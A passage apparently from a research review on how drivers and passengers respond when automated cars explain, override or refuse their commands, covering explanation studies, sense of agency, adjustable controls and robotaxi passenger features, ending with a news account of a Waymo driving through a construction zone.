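| Du and colleagues | The same kinds of action | Within 1 second after | No clear gain in trust |
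| Körber and colleagues | Asked the driver to take over | After the takeover | Better understanding, but no gain in trust |

Timing fits this pattern, and Du and colleagues at least compared early and late explanations directly. But the takeover experiment also differs because the car had to explain its own limits. A driver who learns that the car can't handle roadworks has some reason to trust it less, even if she learns this early.

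The choice of measure probably explains less. The experiments used different questionnaires, and the one in the braking study didn't measure trust as such. But in Du and colleagues' data, people's ratings of how much they trusted the car and how much they liked it correlated at 0.78, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

Content and timing also affect each other. Du and colleagues' advance messages mostly said both what the car would do and why, the combination that seemed to bother the students. At an ordinary speaking pace, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes two or three seconds to say, compared with about one for "Obstacle ahead," so in the experiment with the students the car was already braking before the full sentence ended. With seven seconds' notice, a driver has time to take in a longer message.

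Advance notice might also help without a reason. The message "Car is braking" gave notice but no reason, and it didn't significantly raise acceptance. This suggests that, at one second's notice, the reason matters more than the notice. Neither experiment tested seven seconds' notice without a reason.

Drivers who heard a reason before the car acted were less anxious and felt more in control, according to Du and colleagues' summary of a 2016 study by Koo and colleagues. This result is the most relevant to overrides because the drivers were controlling the car when it braked in an emergency, and could feel it doing something different from what they were doing. Du's team found no such effect on anxiety, and they think this is because their participants weren't driving. Explanations may therefore do more to help drivers tolerate a car's action when it conflicts with their own.

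*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 studies, also finds that reasons work better than descriptions of what the car is doing. It recommends giving reasons before the car acts, but concludes that the best timing needs more research.

### Soothing explanations

A car could also give its reason more sympathetically. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people short videos of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one manoeuvre three times. The car reported only its status or decision in one version, added a neutral reason in another, and gave the same reason with soothing words in a third.

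Both explanations made the situation seem less risky on a five-point scale, the neutral version by 0.25 points and the soothing version by 0.34, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.39). The style of explanation affected trust, and the soothing version left people in a slightly better mood than the neutral one (0.18 points). Neither explanation changed how willing people were to use such a car (p = 0.28). People were about as satisfied with the bare status message as with a full explanation (p = 0.76), which is strange if they wanted reasons. They had no journey to make and nothing at stake, so they may not have cared much.

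Soothing words could easily backfire when a car refuses a command. A passenger who wants to get out, for example, is unlikely to enjoy hearing that the car understands how she feels. Jin and colleagues warn that misplaced emotion can seem patronising or manipulative. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little*, an experiment with 84 people, tested a car agent that called drivers by name, expressed emotions, or did both. People who got both were more likely to see the agent as having a mind with experiences, and the paper warns that overdoing such features may cancel their benefits.

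Some evidence also suggests that people want less talk when a situation seems dangerous. *Information vs situation* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues with several levels of risk. When people perceived the risk as low, explanations that gave a cause for the car's action produced the most trust and silence the least. When they perceived it as high, this reversed. Jin and colleagues found no such reversal. In their study, the style of explanation had much the same effect in emergency braking as in ordinary following, but participants watched videos, which probably didn't frighten them. If Ha and colleagues are right, explanations may work worst in the situations where cars are most likely to override people.

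### Evidence from reviews and real roads

The broadest evidence on explanations and trust covers AI systems in general. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They conclude that explanations contribute to trust but aren't the main influence on it. This fits the car experiments reasonably well, where explanations have real but modest effects that depend on the details.

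On real roads, researchers have mostly studied displays. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites work in real vehicles that confirmed that showing what the car has detected and the path it plans to take helps people keep an appropriate level of trust and makes the car seem more useful. The same paper cites a study in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. In *The influence of system transparency on trust* (2020), some users doubted that they would want such information all the time, and some felt motion sick when they looked at the more engaging content.

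Unlike a spoken explanation, a continuous display informs the driver before the car does something surprising. This may be its main advantage for refusals. If the screen already shows a motorcycle beside the car, the woman on the motorway might see it and not signal, so the car would have no command to refuse.

### When the explanation is wrong

All of the explanations so far were true. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. In an online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They saw each drive three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. If the car was braking for a pedestrian, for example, it might correctly say so, wrongly say that it was braking for a cyclist, or wrongly say that it was merging right because of a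 cyclist.

| Rating after the video | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the columns is highly significant. People lowered their opinion of the car's driving even though it never changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues but was a fairly sensible reaction. If a car says it is braking for a cyclist and there is only a pedestrian, the most natural conclusion is that it can't tell them apart, and that might matter next time. Confidence in the car's driving was also about half a point lower when acting on the mistaken description would have caused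 a crash than when it wouldn't have.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much damage one mistake would do. Two-thirds of the explanations people saw were wrong, and seeing the same drive three times made the errors hard to miss. The experiment also didn't include a car that gave no explanations, so the results can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic mix of errors and also tested whether vague explanations could hide them. Each of the 39 participants took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations, such as saying it was stopping for a "traffic sign" when the light was red. On the other two, its explanations were specific enough to reveal mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The errors never affected the driving.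 After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Visible errors | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, nearly all correct | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, half of them wrong | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

A single small error did little harm. When half of the explanations were wrong, people felt less safe and significantly more anxious than on the ride with one error. Their urge to take over was significantly stronger only when compared with the ride with vague explanations (p = 0.017). One participant felt unable to look at the buildings because they needed to check on the car. Another said the errors "made me trust its judgement less".

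Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations if the car perceives its surroundings accurately, but the ratings support a weaker claim. People felt almost as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly all correct. Being specific therefore did very little to make people feel safer, and it risked reducing their sense of safety by much more if the explanations were wrong more often.

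### Trust that matches the car

Passengers can't use a vague explanation to tell a reliable car from an unreliable one, though a manufacturer could read those results as a reason to keep explanations vague. If a car misidentifies half of what it detects, its passengers should feel less safe, and the specific explanations had that effect. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

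For overrides, a simple measure of calibration is how much more often people accept the car's decision when it is right than when it is wrong:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{car right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{car wrong})$$

Suppose drivers accept 60% of correct overrides and 60% of wrong ones, so $D$ is 0. A friendlier voice might raise both rates to 80%. Drivers would then trust the car more, but $D$ would still be 0 and they would accept more of its mistakes. If the car instead says "Motorcycle beside you" and drivers look, they might accept 90% of correct overrides and only 30% of wrong ones. $D$ would then be 0.6, even though drivers may accept fewer overrides in total if the car is often wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why average trust is a limited measure.

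Measuring $D$ requires a car that sometimes overrides people wrongly, and few of these experiments used anything like this. The cars in the studies of braking, timing and soothing words always acted reasonably, as did the car in the main experiment of *Information vs situation*, where 206 licensed drivers judged scenes online. In one scene, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. People whose display showed more information trusted the car more and felt more comfortable. But since the car was right, the study can't show whether they would have noticed if it had slowed for nothing.

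The experiments with wrong explanations come closer, because people did respond to errors. But they lost trust in a car that was driving faultlessly. Whether this made their trust more accurate depends on whether the errors were signs of poor perception or just mistakes in the wording, which a passenger can't easily tell. A carmaker could create this problem by adding a separate language model to explain the car's decisions, if the model sometimes gives reasons that had nothing to do with them.

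### Explaining a refusal

Giving drivers advance notice is the best-supported way to make an explanation work, but an emergency doesn't leave enough time for it. Du and colleagues gave their drivers seven seconds' notice, during which a car at 100 km/h would cover almost 200 metres, while emergency steering begins only about a second and a half before impact. *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), which was partly motivated by the aim of stopping drivers from counter-steering, reports that more detailed explanations of a car's interventions gave people more confidence in the system. But its participants watched videos, so they couldn't counter-steer, and a driver can't absorb much detail in a second and a half.

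Explaining a refusal poses a different timing problem, even when nothing is urgent. The car can't explain why it is refusing a command until the driver gives it, for example by pressing the indicator, and by then it is already not doing what she asked. An explanation at that point would fall between the early and late ones in the timing experiment. It may be closer to the early ones in that the refusal is still going on and she can still decide what to do about it. In the firefighting game, a reason given at that point seemed to help trust only later.

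The command also creates a disagreement that most of these experiments lacked. Somebody watching a car slow down has no particular view about whether it should. The woman who indicates has usually checked her mirrors and thinks the lane is clear, so the explanation has to change her mind. Suppose she is 95% sure that nothing is there, and the car says there is a motorcycle. If she thinks the car would say this 95% of the time when a motorcycle is there and 2% of the time when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule the odds that there is one are

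$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.95}{0.02} = 2.5$$

or about 71%. She would probably wait. If past mistakes have led her to think that the car invents a motorcycle 10% of the time, the odds fall to 0.5, or 33%, and she would still believe that the lane is clear. A passenger who had no view beforehand and started at even odds would believe the car in both cases, at 98% and 90%. Wrong explanations could therefore do much more damage to a car that refuses commands than the experiments with passengers suggest.

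A driver's command helps the car judge when to explain its actions. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that people need an explanation when a car's behaviour contradicts their expectations, and that its value depends on what they have already noticed. Telling a driver about a pedestrian she has already seen is a distraction. The researchers propose using the driver's gaze to infer what she has noticed. A command can make this much easier, because a driver who tries to move into an occupied lane has almost certainly missed something, although the same isn't true of a driver who tries to speed.

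Explanations may also matter more when people can't overrule the system. *Why should I trust you*, a study of AI services, reports that detailed explanations can increase trust and acceptance when customers have limited control. This is somewhat encouraging for cars that passengers can't overrule, although the people in that study weren't in a moving vehicle.

If the car gives a reason that the driver can check, such as "Motorcycle beside you", its past mistakes matter much less, because she can turn her head and rely far more on what she sees than on her estimate of how often the car is wrong. If the car isn't sure what it has detected, "Something beside you" would work nearly as well and be wrong less often.

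## The feeling of control when the machine takes part

A driver whose car stops her from changing lanes may see a motorcycle beside her and agree that the car was right, yet still feel that she is no longer really driving. Psychologists have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects, in people who steered simulated aircraft, moved dots around a screen or braked behind other cars. In most of these experiments, people lose control gradually, as a machine takes over more of a task without opposing anything they are trying to do. Only a few come close to testing an override, in which the machine counteracts what someone is doing in the middle of the action.

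### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known explanation of the feeling of control is the comparator model. When a person moves, her brain uses the command it sends to the muscles to predict what she will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what she actually sees and feels. If the two match, she feels that she caused the movement, and if they don't, that feeling weakens.

Wen and colleagues think this model explains people's control over their own bodies well, but not their control over outside objects such as cars. They describe an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions for each one in advance. The participants hadn't sent any commands to their own muscles, so knowing what was about to happen was apparently enough to create that feeling.

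Choosing matters as well. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 students play a game in which a computer inflated a balloon until they stopped it. The computer always did the pumping, but the students had more or less say in how it started. They rated their control over the inflation from 1 to 7:

| How the inflation started | Felt control |
|---|---|
| The student chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
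| The computer chose the key, the student the moment | 4.58 |
| The computer chose both, and started anyway if the student didn't press | 4.10 |
| The computer started by itself | 3.77 |

People felt half a point more in control when they could choose which key to press, even though the choice did not affect the balloon. Chen and Zhang also cite a 2023 experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, in which people felt less agency when a machine decided what to do or whether to do it, but not significantly less when it decided only the timing. If this holds in cars, a car that changes lanes three seconds late, after the motorcycle has passed, should reduce the driver's sense of agency much less than a car that refuses to change lanes.

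An override disrupts nearly everything that gives a driver the feeling of control at once. A driver who has decided to change lanes turns the wheel and expects the car to cross the line, but the wheel pushes back and the car stays in its lane. A driver who has let the car drive for the past hour has much less to be disappointed about, because she has no particular intention for the next few seconds.

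Experiments with pairs of people gave similar results. According to Wen and colleagues, when two people shared an intention, both felt a strong sense of agency, whether they were deciding or following. When their intentions conflicted, only the person who decided felt it, and in an override the car is the one that decides.

### Intentional binding

Ratings of control are easy to bias, so many researchers use a less obvious measure, intentional binding. This is people's tendency to judge the interval between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is.

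Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) first reproduced the usual result in *Intentional Binding*. Forty people pressed a key, and a symbol on the screen changed colour 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. The real delay averaged 500 milliseconds, but they held the bar for about 351. When they only watched a symbol appear and change colour by itself, they held it for about 421. By the usual reasoning, the sense of agency had made the delay feel 70 milliseconds shorter.

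However, people pressed a key in only one of the two conditions, and movement alone can distort the perception of time. Gutzeit and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 40 people, who all pressed a key in both conditions. In the comparison condition, the symbol was already changing colour at random, so the change after the key press seemed likely to have happened anyway.

| Experiment | Judged delay when the person caused the change | Judged delay in the comparison condition | Binding |
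|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison without a key press | 351 ms | 421 ms | 70 ms |
| Comparison with a key press | 369 ms | 357 ms | −12 ms |

The binding disappeared (p = 0.50), although people still felt responsible for the colour change in only one of the two conditions. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the usual size. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may compress the time between any events that seem to belong together, whether or not they feel they caused them.

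One objection is that participants may have sensed that they had stopped the random colour changes, which always ended after the key press. The question about responsibility wouldn't have covered that kind of agency. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on binding alone, especially when a study compares acting with watching.

Binding is also impractical in a moving car because it requires a noticeable delay between an action and its effect. Wen and colleagues point out that such a delay would be unnatural and could greatly disturb driving.

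### More autopilot, less agency

The best-known study of agency and automation, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), relies partly on binding. The researchers recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it took three steps, which the researchers gradually handed over to the computer.

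| Level of automation | Choosing a new heading | Dialling it in | Pressing the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the heading was engaged, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

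With each step towards full automation, participants judged the delays to be longer and gave lower ratings. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a sign of a gradual loss of agency. The effect was clear at the two longer delays but not at 0.75 seconds, which is already slow for a car's response to its steering wheel.

The criticism of binding applies to the highest level, where participants had no button to press and judged the time from a light and a sound. It doesn't explain the differences between the other three levels, because people pressed the same button at all of them. But participants who had just chosen and dialled in a heading had been busier, and people who are paying less attention to time may judge it as shorter, so the estimates could partly reflect how much people had to do.

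Berberian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures. This is less impressive than it sounds because they calculated each person's correlation from only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

The ratings are more convincing, and the step from the first level to the second is the most relevant to cars. At the second level, people still dialled in the heading and pressed the button, but they felt less responsible because the computer had given them the heading. A car that chooses a lane change and prompts its driver to confirm it could have the same effect.

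The experiment doesn't show how an override would affect people, though, because the computer never rejected a heading that a participant had chosen. Participants lost control gradually instead.

### Machines that correct a mistake

People can feel more in control when a machine ignores some of their commands. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people steered a dot towards a goal. The dot responded late, which made the game very difficult. People felt considerably more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. Another research group later found that such help still worked when people knew about it.

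Each ignored command was technically a refusal, but the computer helped the dot reach the goal, as the players wanted. This matches the guardian-angel game, where most players would accept a car that corrected their slips but far fewer wanted one that corrected their decisions. A driver who accidentally drifts towards the motorcycle might feel just as much in control after a correction. But a correction would stop the woman who has decided to change lanes from doing what she wants, at least until she sees the motorcycle.

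People can lose some of their sense of control even when a machine helps them reach their goal. Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which operators of a remote construction machine kept a strong sense of agency when the computer blended their movements with an ideal path, but lost much of it when the computer helped only with reaching the goal. A car that blocks a lane change and takes the driver to the same exit by another route might therefore leave her feeling overruled.

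In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested well-matched assistance in a driving simulator. Nineteen young men drove at about 60 km/h until another car cut in and suddenly slowed to 47 or 29 km/h. In half of the 40 trials, their car automatically began to brake a tenth of a second later. The researchers hadn't told them about this assistance.

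The drivers rated their control over the car's speed at more than 5 out of 7 in every condition, and the assistance made no detectable difference to these ratings (p = 0.89). But they thought they had driven better with it (p = 0.026), and they kept a steadier speed afterwards (p < 0.001), though not a significantly steadier distance.

The drivers had this feeling of control even though they did strikingly little. In pilot tests, people took about 0.7 seconds to press the brake, so the car began braking 0.6 seconds before they did. Braking at 5 m/s², it could slow by about 11 km/h in that time. When the other car slowed to 47 km/h, the assistance had therefore done about four-fifths of the necessary braking before a typical driver touched the pedal.

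The drivers may not have noticed the car intervening. In a 2018 experiment by some of the same researchers, the car steered only when it was leaving the road, and drivers felt significantly less agency than when they drove without help. Wen and colleagues suggest that those drivers could easily detect the steering. Braking that begins just before the driver's own is much harder to detect.

Drivers took credit for the work of the hidden assistance, and someone who believes she reacts quickly may follow too closely in a car without the system. The assistance also can't stay hidden when it opposes a deliberate command, since a driver who presses the accelerator will notice if the car brakes. The researchers left out assistance that conflicts with the driver's intention because they considered it well established that such conflict greatly reduces the sense of agency. They may well be right,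 but the study they cite is a laboratory experiment on mismatched sensory effects, which is very different from a car steering against its driver.

### Machines that push the other way

Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, came closer to contradicting people while they were moving. Twenty-two people used a handle to move a cursor to one of three targets. In two of the three sets of trials, a motor pushed the handle for 0.3 seconds, starting 0.2 seconds after they began to move. The force peaked at about the weight of one kilogram. The motor pushed towards the right target in one set and towards a wrong one in the other. In the third set, it didn't push.

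| Push from the motor | Felt agency (0 to 1) | Underestimate of the delay before the cursor followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Towards the right target | 0.68 | 78 ms |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | 47 ms |

People rated their agency highest when the machine didn't push, but only the difference between no push and a wrong push was clearly significant (p < 0.005). A correct push raised ratings only in comparison with a wrong one, and that difference narrowly missed significance, although Endo and colleagues emphasise that people felt more agency when the machine helped them correctly. The time estimates pointed to more agency with a correct push, but the overall effect of the push on them wasn't significant (p = 0.115).

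The results suggest that being contradicted reduces agency more than being helped does. But the loss was moderate, and people whose hand the machine had just pushed the wrong way still rated their agency above the middle of the scale. They also overcame the push nearly every time, missing the correct target in only 2.7% of trials. A driver who can't overpower her car would feel the push and also fail to go where she intended, which is probably much worse.

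Drivers also prevailed over the car in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the 2026 Delft study that found they felt less understood when the car's steering conflicted with theirs. In the study, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road in a partially automated car. On each automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist that it had supposedly failed to detect, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one mode, driver and car both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the car stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a very light force.

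None of the researchers' five predictions held. They had expected several aspects of driving, such as slow reactions and hard steering, to go with a weaker feeling of control, but drivers who reacted later felt more in control (p = 0.014). When the driver and the car were both steering, more conflict between them also went with a stronger feeling of control, although this came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

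Some drivers nevertheless said that forces against their intention felt as if the car was taking control away from them. These findings are easier to reconcile if the feeling of control depends on whether the driver overpowers the car. A driver who does so to avoid hitting a motorcyclist has clear proof that her steering works, and a late, large correction makes this more obvious than an early, small one. She can feel completely misunderstood by the car and still feel in control of it. If she pushes just as hard and the car overpowers her, she learns that her steering does not work.

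The study is a poor guide to how drivers react to a justified override, because the car overrode a driver who was right. It also shows that drivers can feel understood by a car that understands nothing. The car followed a prerecorded route and never adapted to its driver, so any sense of being understood came from how well the route happened to suit her.

Drivers can also disagree with an automated car's decision about who should be driving. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026), a simulator study of 33 people, investigates how transfers of control affect drivers' sense of agency, perceived danger and trust. It also examines whether drivers agree with the car's decisions to transfer control, which most agency studies omit. Agreement matters because the same physical transfer contradicts a driver only if she objects to it.

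### Giving people something to do

If people lose their sense of agency because the car makes all the decisions, a manufacturer could let them make some of those decisions again. Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019), in *Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving*, replaced the steering wheel and pedals with a small stick between the seats. The car drove itself, but the person could use the stick to start a lane change, overtake, or adjust the distance to the car in front.

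Forty-two people recruited at a German university drove a simulator manually, with the stick, and with full automation that gave them nothing to do. After each drive, they rated three statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Manual | Stick | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was always in control | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| I could always intervene in time | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| I am responsible if an accident happens | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

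The stick restored half of the feeling of control that people lost under full automation. It restored about three-quarters of the lost feeling of responsibility, but only a little over a quarter of the lost feeling of being able to intervene, and that last gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069).

Siebert and colleagues see the increase in responsibility as a benefit, since people who feel responsible may pay more attention. But it is also a problem, because the participants felt almost as responsible for a crash as when driving manually, although they didn't think they could do much more to prevent one than a passenger could.

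The stick was also partly fake. For lane changes and overtaking, a recorded voice told people which manoeuvre to make. The researchers told them that the stick recognised particular movements, but moving it in any direction and letting it return started the planned manoeuvre. Some people may have realised this, but the researchers didn't check. The stick did work properly for adjusting the distance to the car in front, which probably explains some of the higher ratings.

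In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis from Delft, Avgousti (2025) gave more power to 36 participants, who rode in a simulated Level 5 car in virtual reality. An "Inform" button made the car more cautious, or made a stationary car creep forward. An "Intervene" button reversed the car's decision, so a car that was stopping for an obstacle would keep going. After seven seconds, the car returned to its normal behaviour.

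Everyone first rode without buttons or explanations, then with buttons, and finally with buttons and explanations. Half the participants heard the explanations and the other half read them. Trust was 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who heard the explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they pressed the buttons.

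When participants ranked the rides by comfort, 32 of the 36 put the one with buttons and explanations first. Everyone took the rides in the same order, so they may have preferred it partly because they had got used to the car. Twelve people preferred having no buttons to having buttons without explanations. This could be because people find control without information burdensome, or because Avgousti had told everyone to press the buttons as much as possible on that ride, when pressing them too often could cause a minor collision.

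The thesis concludes that the buttons increased trust among people who liked them. The 17 participants who spoke positively about the buttons trusted the car more than the other 19 (5.03 against 4.35, p = 0.047). But Avgousti measured trust only after the last ride, so people who already trusted the car may have been happier with everything in it, including the buttons. Testing whether the buttons increased trust would require a comparison with people who never had them.

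Across the two groups, people pressed the buttons an average of about seven times during the ten-minute final ride, although the car could handle everything by itself. Each press of "Intervene" could make a correct decision worse, which is a serious drawback of giving passengers real power. A manufacturer would probably want the car to refuse some presses, but this experiment didn't test that.

People's wish for control also depends heavily on the situation. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports a survey of 206 drivers, apparently the same people who judged the car that slowed down near a school. Drivers who trusted the car more also let it do more (r = 0.58). Their trust was fairly consistent between the school scene and one in which another car cut in on a motorway, but how much they let the car do in one scene was unrelated to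 how much they let it do in the other (r = −0.002).

A single setting for how much control someone wants would therefore work badly, and a control that is always available but optional may work better. Several people commented that they wanted to be able to take over even though they trusted the car, but only 14 people left comments, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. It probably matters that the control is optional, since drivers in Du and colleagues' experiment trusted a car less when it kept asking for their approval.

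### Controls that do very little

A control can make people feel in control even if they rarely use it. An emergency stop button may reassure a driver who never presses it, and this reassurance isn't misleading as long as the button works when she needs it. The British drivers with speed limiters seldom overruled them on most roads, yet they generally felt more control over their speeding with the limiter than without it.

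A control that does nothing can have the same effect for a while. Siebert's stick worked because the voice told people what to do and the car then did it, so nobody ever wanted a manoeuvre that the researchers hadn't planned. On a real journey, people's wishes would sometimes differ from the car's plan. Suppose this happened once in every 20 times that someone used a fake control, and that each time she noticed. After 50 uses, the chance that she still hadn't discovered the trick would be

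$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The one-in-20 figure is invented, but it illustrates why a fake control would be unlikely to survive daily use. The control would also fail exactly when she needed it, which is when she and the car disagree. She would then learn both that the car was overriding her and that she had been misled about the control, and she would have good reason to doubt the emergency button too.

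Fake controls would be wrong even if nobody discovered them. They make people feel responsible for things they can't affect. A passenger who believes she can prevent a crash may also spend the last second before it pressing a useless button instead of bracing herself.

A control can have limited power without misleading the driver if the car makes the limits clear. An indicator could mean "change lanes when it is safe", and a display could show that the car has accepted the request and is waiting for a motorcycle to pass. The driver would still decide what the car does and whether it does it, and the car would decide only when. Zanatto's results suggest that people would lose little of their sense of agency under this design, which would also turn many refusals into short delays.

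Some requests will remain impossible, for instance if the car passes the exit before a gap opens. Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that a real version of their stick would have to tell drivers when it can't carry out a manoeuvre. That message would be a refusal, so their encouraging ratings apply only to a car that carries out every request.

### Feeling in control and taking risks

A stronger sense of agency can come with more risk-taking. In Chen and Zhang's balloon game, each pump earned students a little money, which they lost if the balloon burst. In a first experiment, counting only balloons that didn't burst, 55 students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped. In the experiment on choosing how the inflation started, students stopped later on trials where they felt more in control (22.5 pumps against 19.8).

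A third experiment added warnings that a balloon might burst. When 80% of balloons came with a warning, the 51 students felt more in control than when 20% did (3.9 versus 3.5 out of 7), and they pumped the balloons more (37.4 versus 32.5). Chen and Zhang argue that automation changes risk-taking partly by changing people's sense of agency.

The results also have simpler explanations. The warning appeared when the balloon was about half full, so a student who had worked this out could sensibly keep pumping. In the first experiment, the computer pumped about three times a second, which gave a cautious student a reason to stop early. The link between felt control and risk is also a correlation, and the students faced nothing like the danger of a crash.

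Something similar may happen in driving. Siebert's participants followed the car in front more closely when they set the distance with the stick than when they used the pedals. Siebert and colleagues think this is because the stick adjusted the gap in steps of a tenth of a second, which let people settle close to the shortest distance that felt comfortable. Whichever explanation is right, a car that lets people choose the gap needs a minimum, and a driver who tries to go below it will get another refusal.

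## Robotaxi passengers whose commands have no effect

Robotaxi passengers can't adjust the gap to the car in front or push back against a steering wheel. They can only make requests, and the car decides when and where to carry them out. Robotaxis are therefore the closest real-world case to a self-driving car that refuses a live command, but most of the evidence on how passengers react comes from news reports about rides that went wrong.

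### What passengers can ask for

Waymo's *In-car features* permits passengers to use only the screens and the seat and window controls. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) covers a four-seat robotaxi. Passengers can end the ride early in all three robotaxis.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
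| How to ask | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a Stop button on the ceiling | "Pull Over" on the screen, or a call to support |
| What happens next | The car looks for a safe place to stop unless the passenger cancels | The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway | A support agent confirms the request by voice, and the car pulls over once it is safe |
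| Last resort | Call support or 911 | Pull the door lever all the way up | Use the emergency door handle, if support says to get out or can't be reached |

Waymo and Tesla passengers can also change their destination in the app. But the three companies' instructions include no command to speed up, change lanes or drive on after the car has stopped, so the woman on the motorway couldn't have asked a robotaxi to change lanes. The companies have therefore avoided many rejected commands by leaving out the ones a car would most often have to reject.

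Passengers can only request a stop, even when the button looks like a brake. Tesla's Stop button starts "an immediate pull over request", ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. At MOIA, a Volkswagen company testing automated vehicles with safety drivers aboard, the red SOS/Stop button connects the passenger to a control centre. MOIA warns that it may exclude people from the test for misusing the button, which could deter a passenger who is unsure whether a problem counts as an emergency.

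Support staff don't necessarily have more control than the passenger. Zoox tells passengers that its staff can stop the car, but The Autopian, after checking with Waymo, reports that nobody drives Waymo's cars remotely. The car can also end a ride by itself. Waymo tells passengers that its cars may pull over, or even stop in the road, if they determine this is safest.

Tesla's guide explains what a passenger can do if she asks the car to pull over and it doesn't stop, or if she is in imminent danger. She can pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which releases the door mechanically, and the car should then stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At highway speed, though, it may start to pull over instead of stopping at once. A light pull on the lever doesn't stop the ride.

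The Cybercab's doors are a better example of how a car can block an action. If the car detects an obstruction, it won't open the door automatically, and the icon on the screen changes to "Hold to Open". A passenger who can see that the way is clear can hold the icon to open the door. She can tell that the car has kept the door closed, check whether it was right to do so, and override it with a deliberate action. This design suits a door, where a mistake usually does little harm, but it would be much riskier to let a passenger override the car to make it stop in front of a lorry.

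Some Cybercab passengers have also seen an on-screen joystick that seemed to offer manual control. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, two of them couldn't move the car with it. The joystick is for first responders, who have to call Tesla and show a badge before they can use it, so for passengers it has the same drawbacks as a fake control.

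### Through the cones on Highway 101

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco in a Waymo. About five minutes into their journey along Highway 101, the car reached a construction zone. According to Slade's account in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

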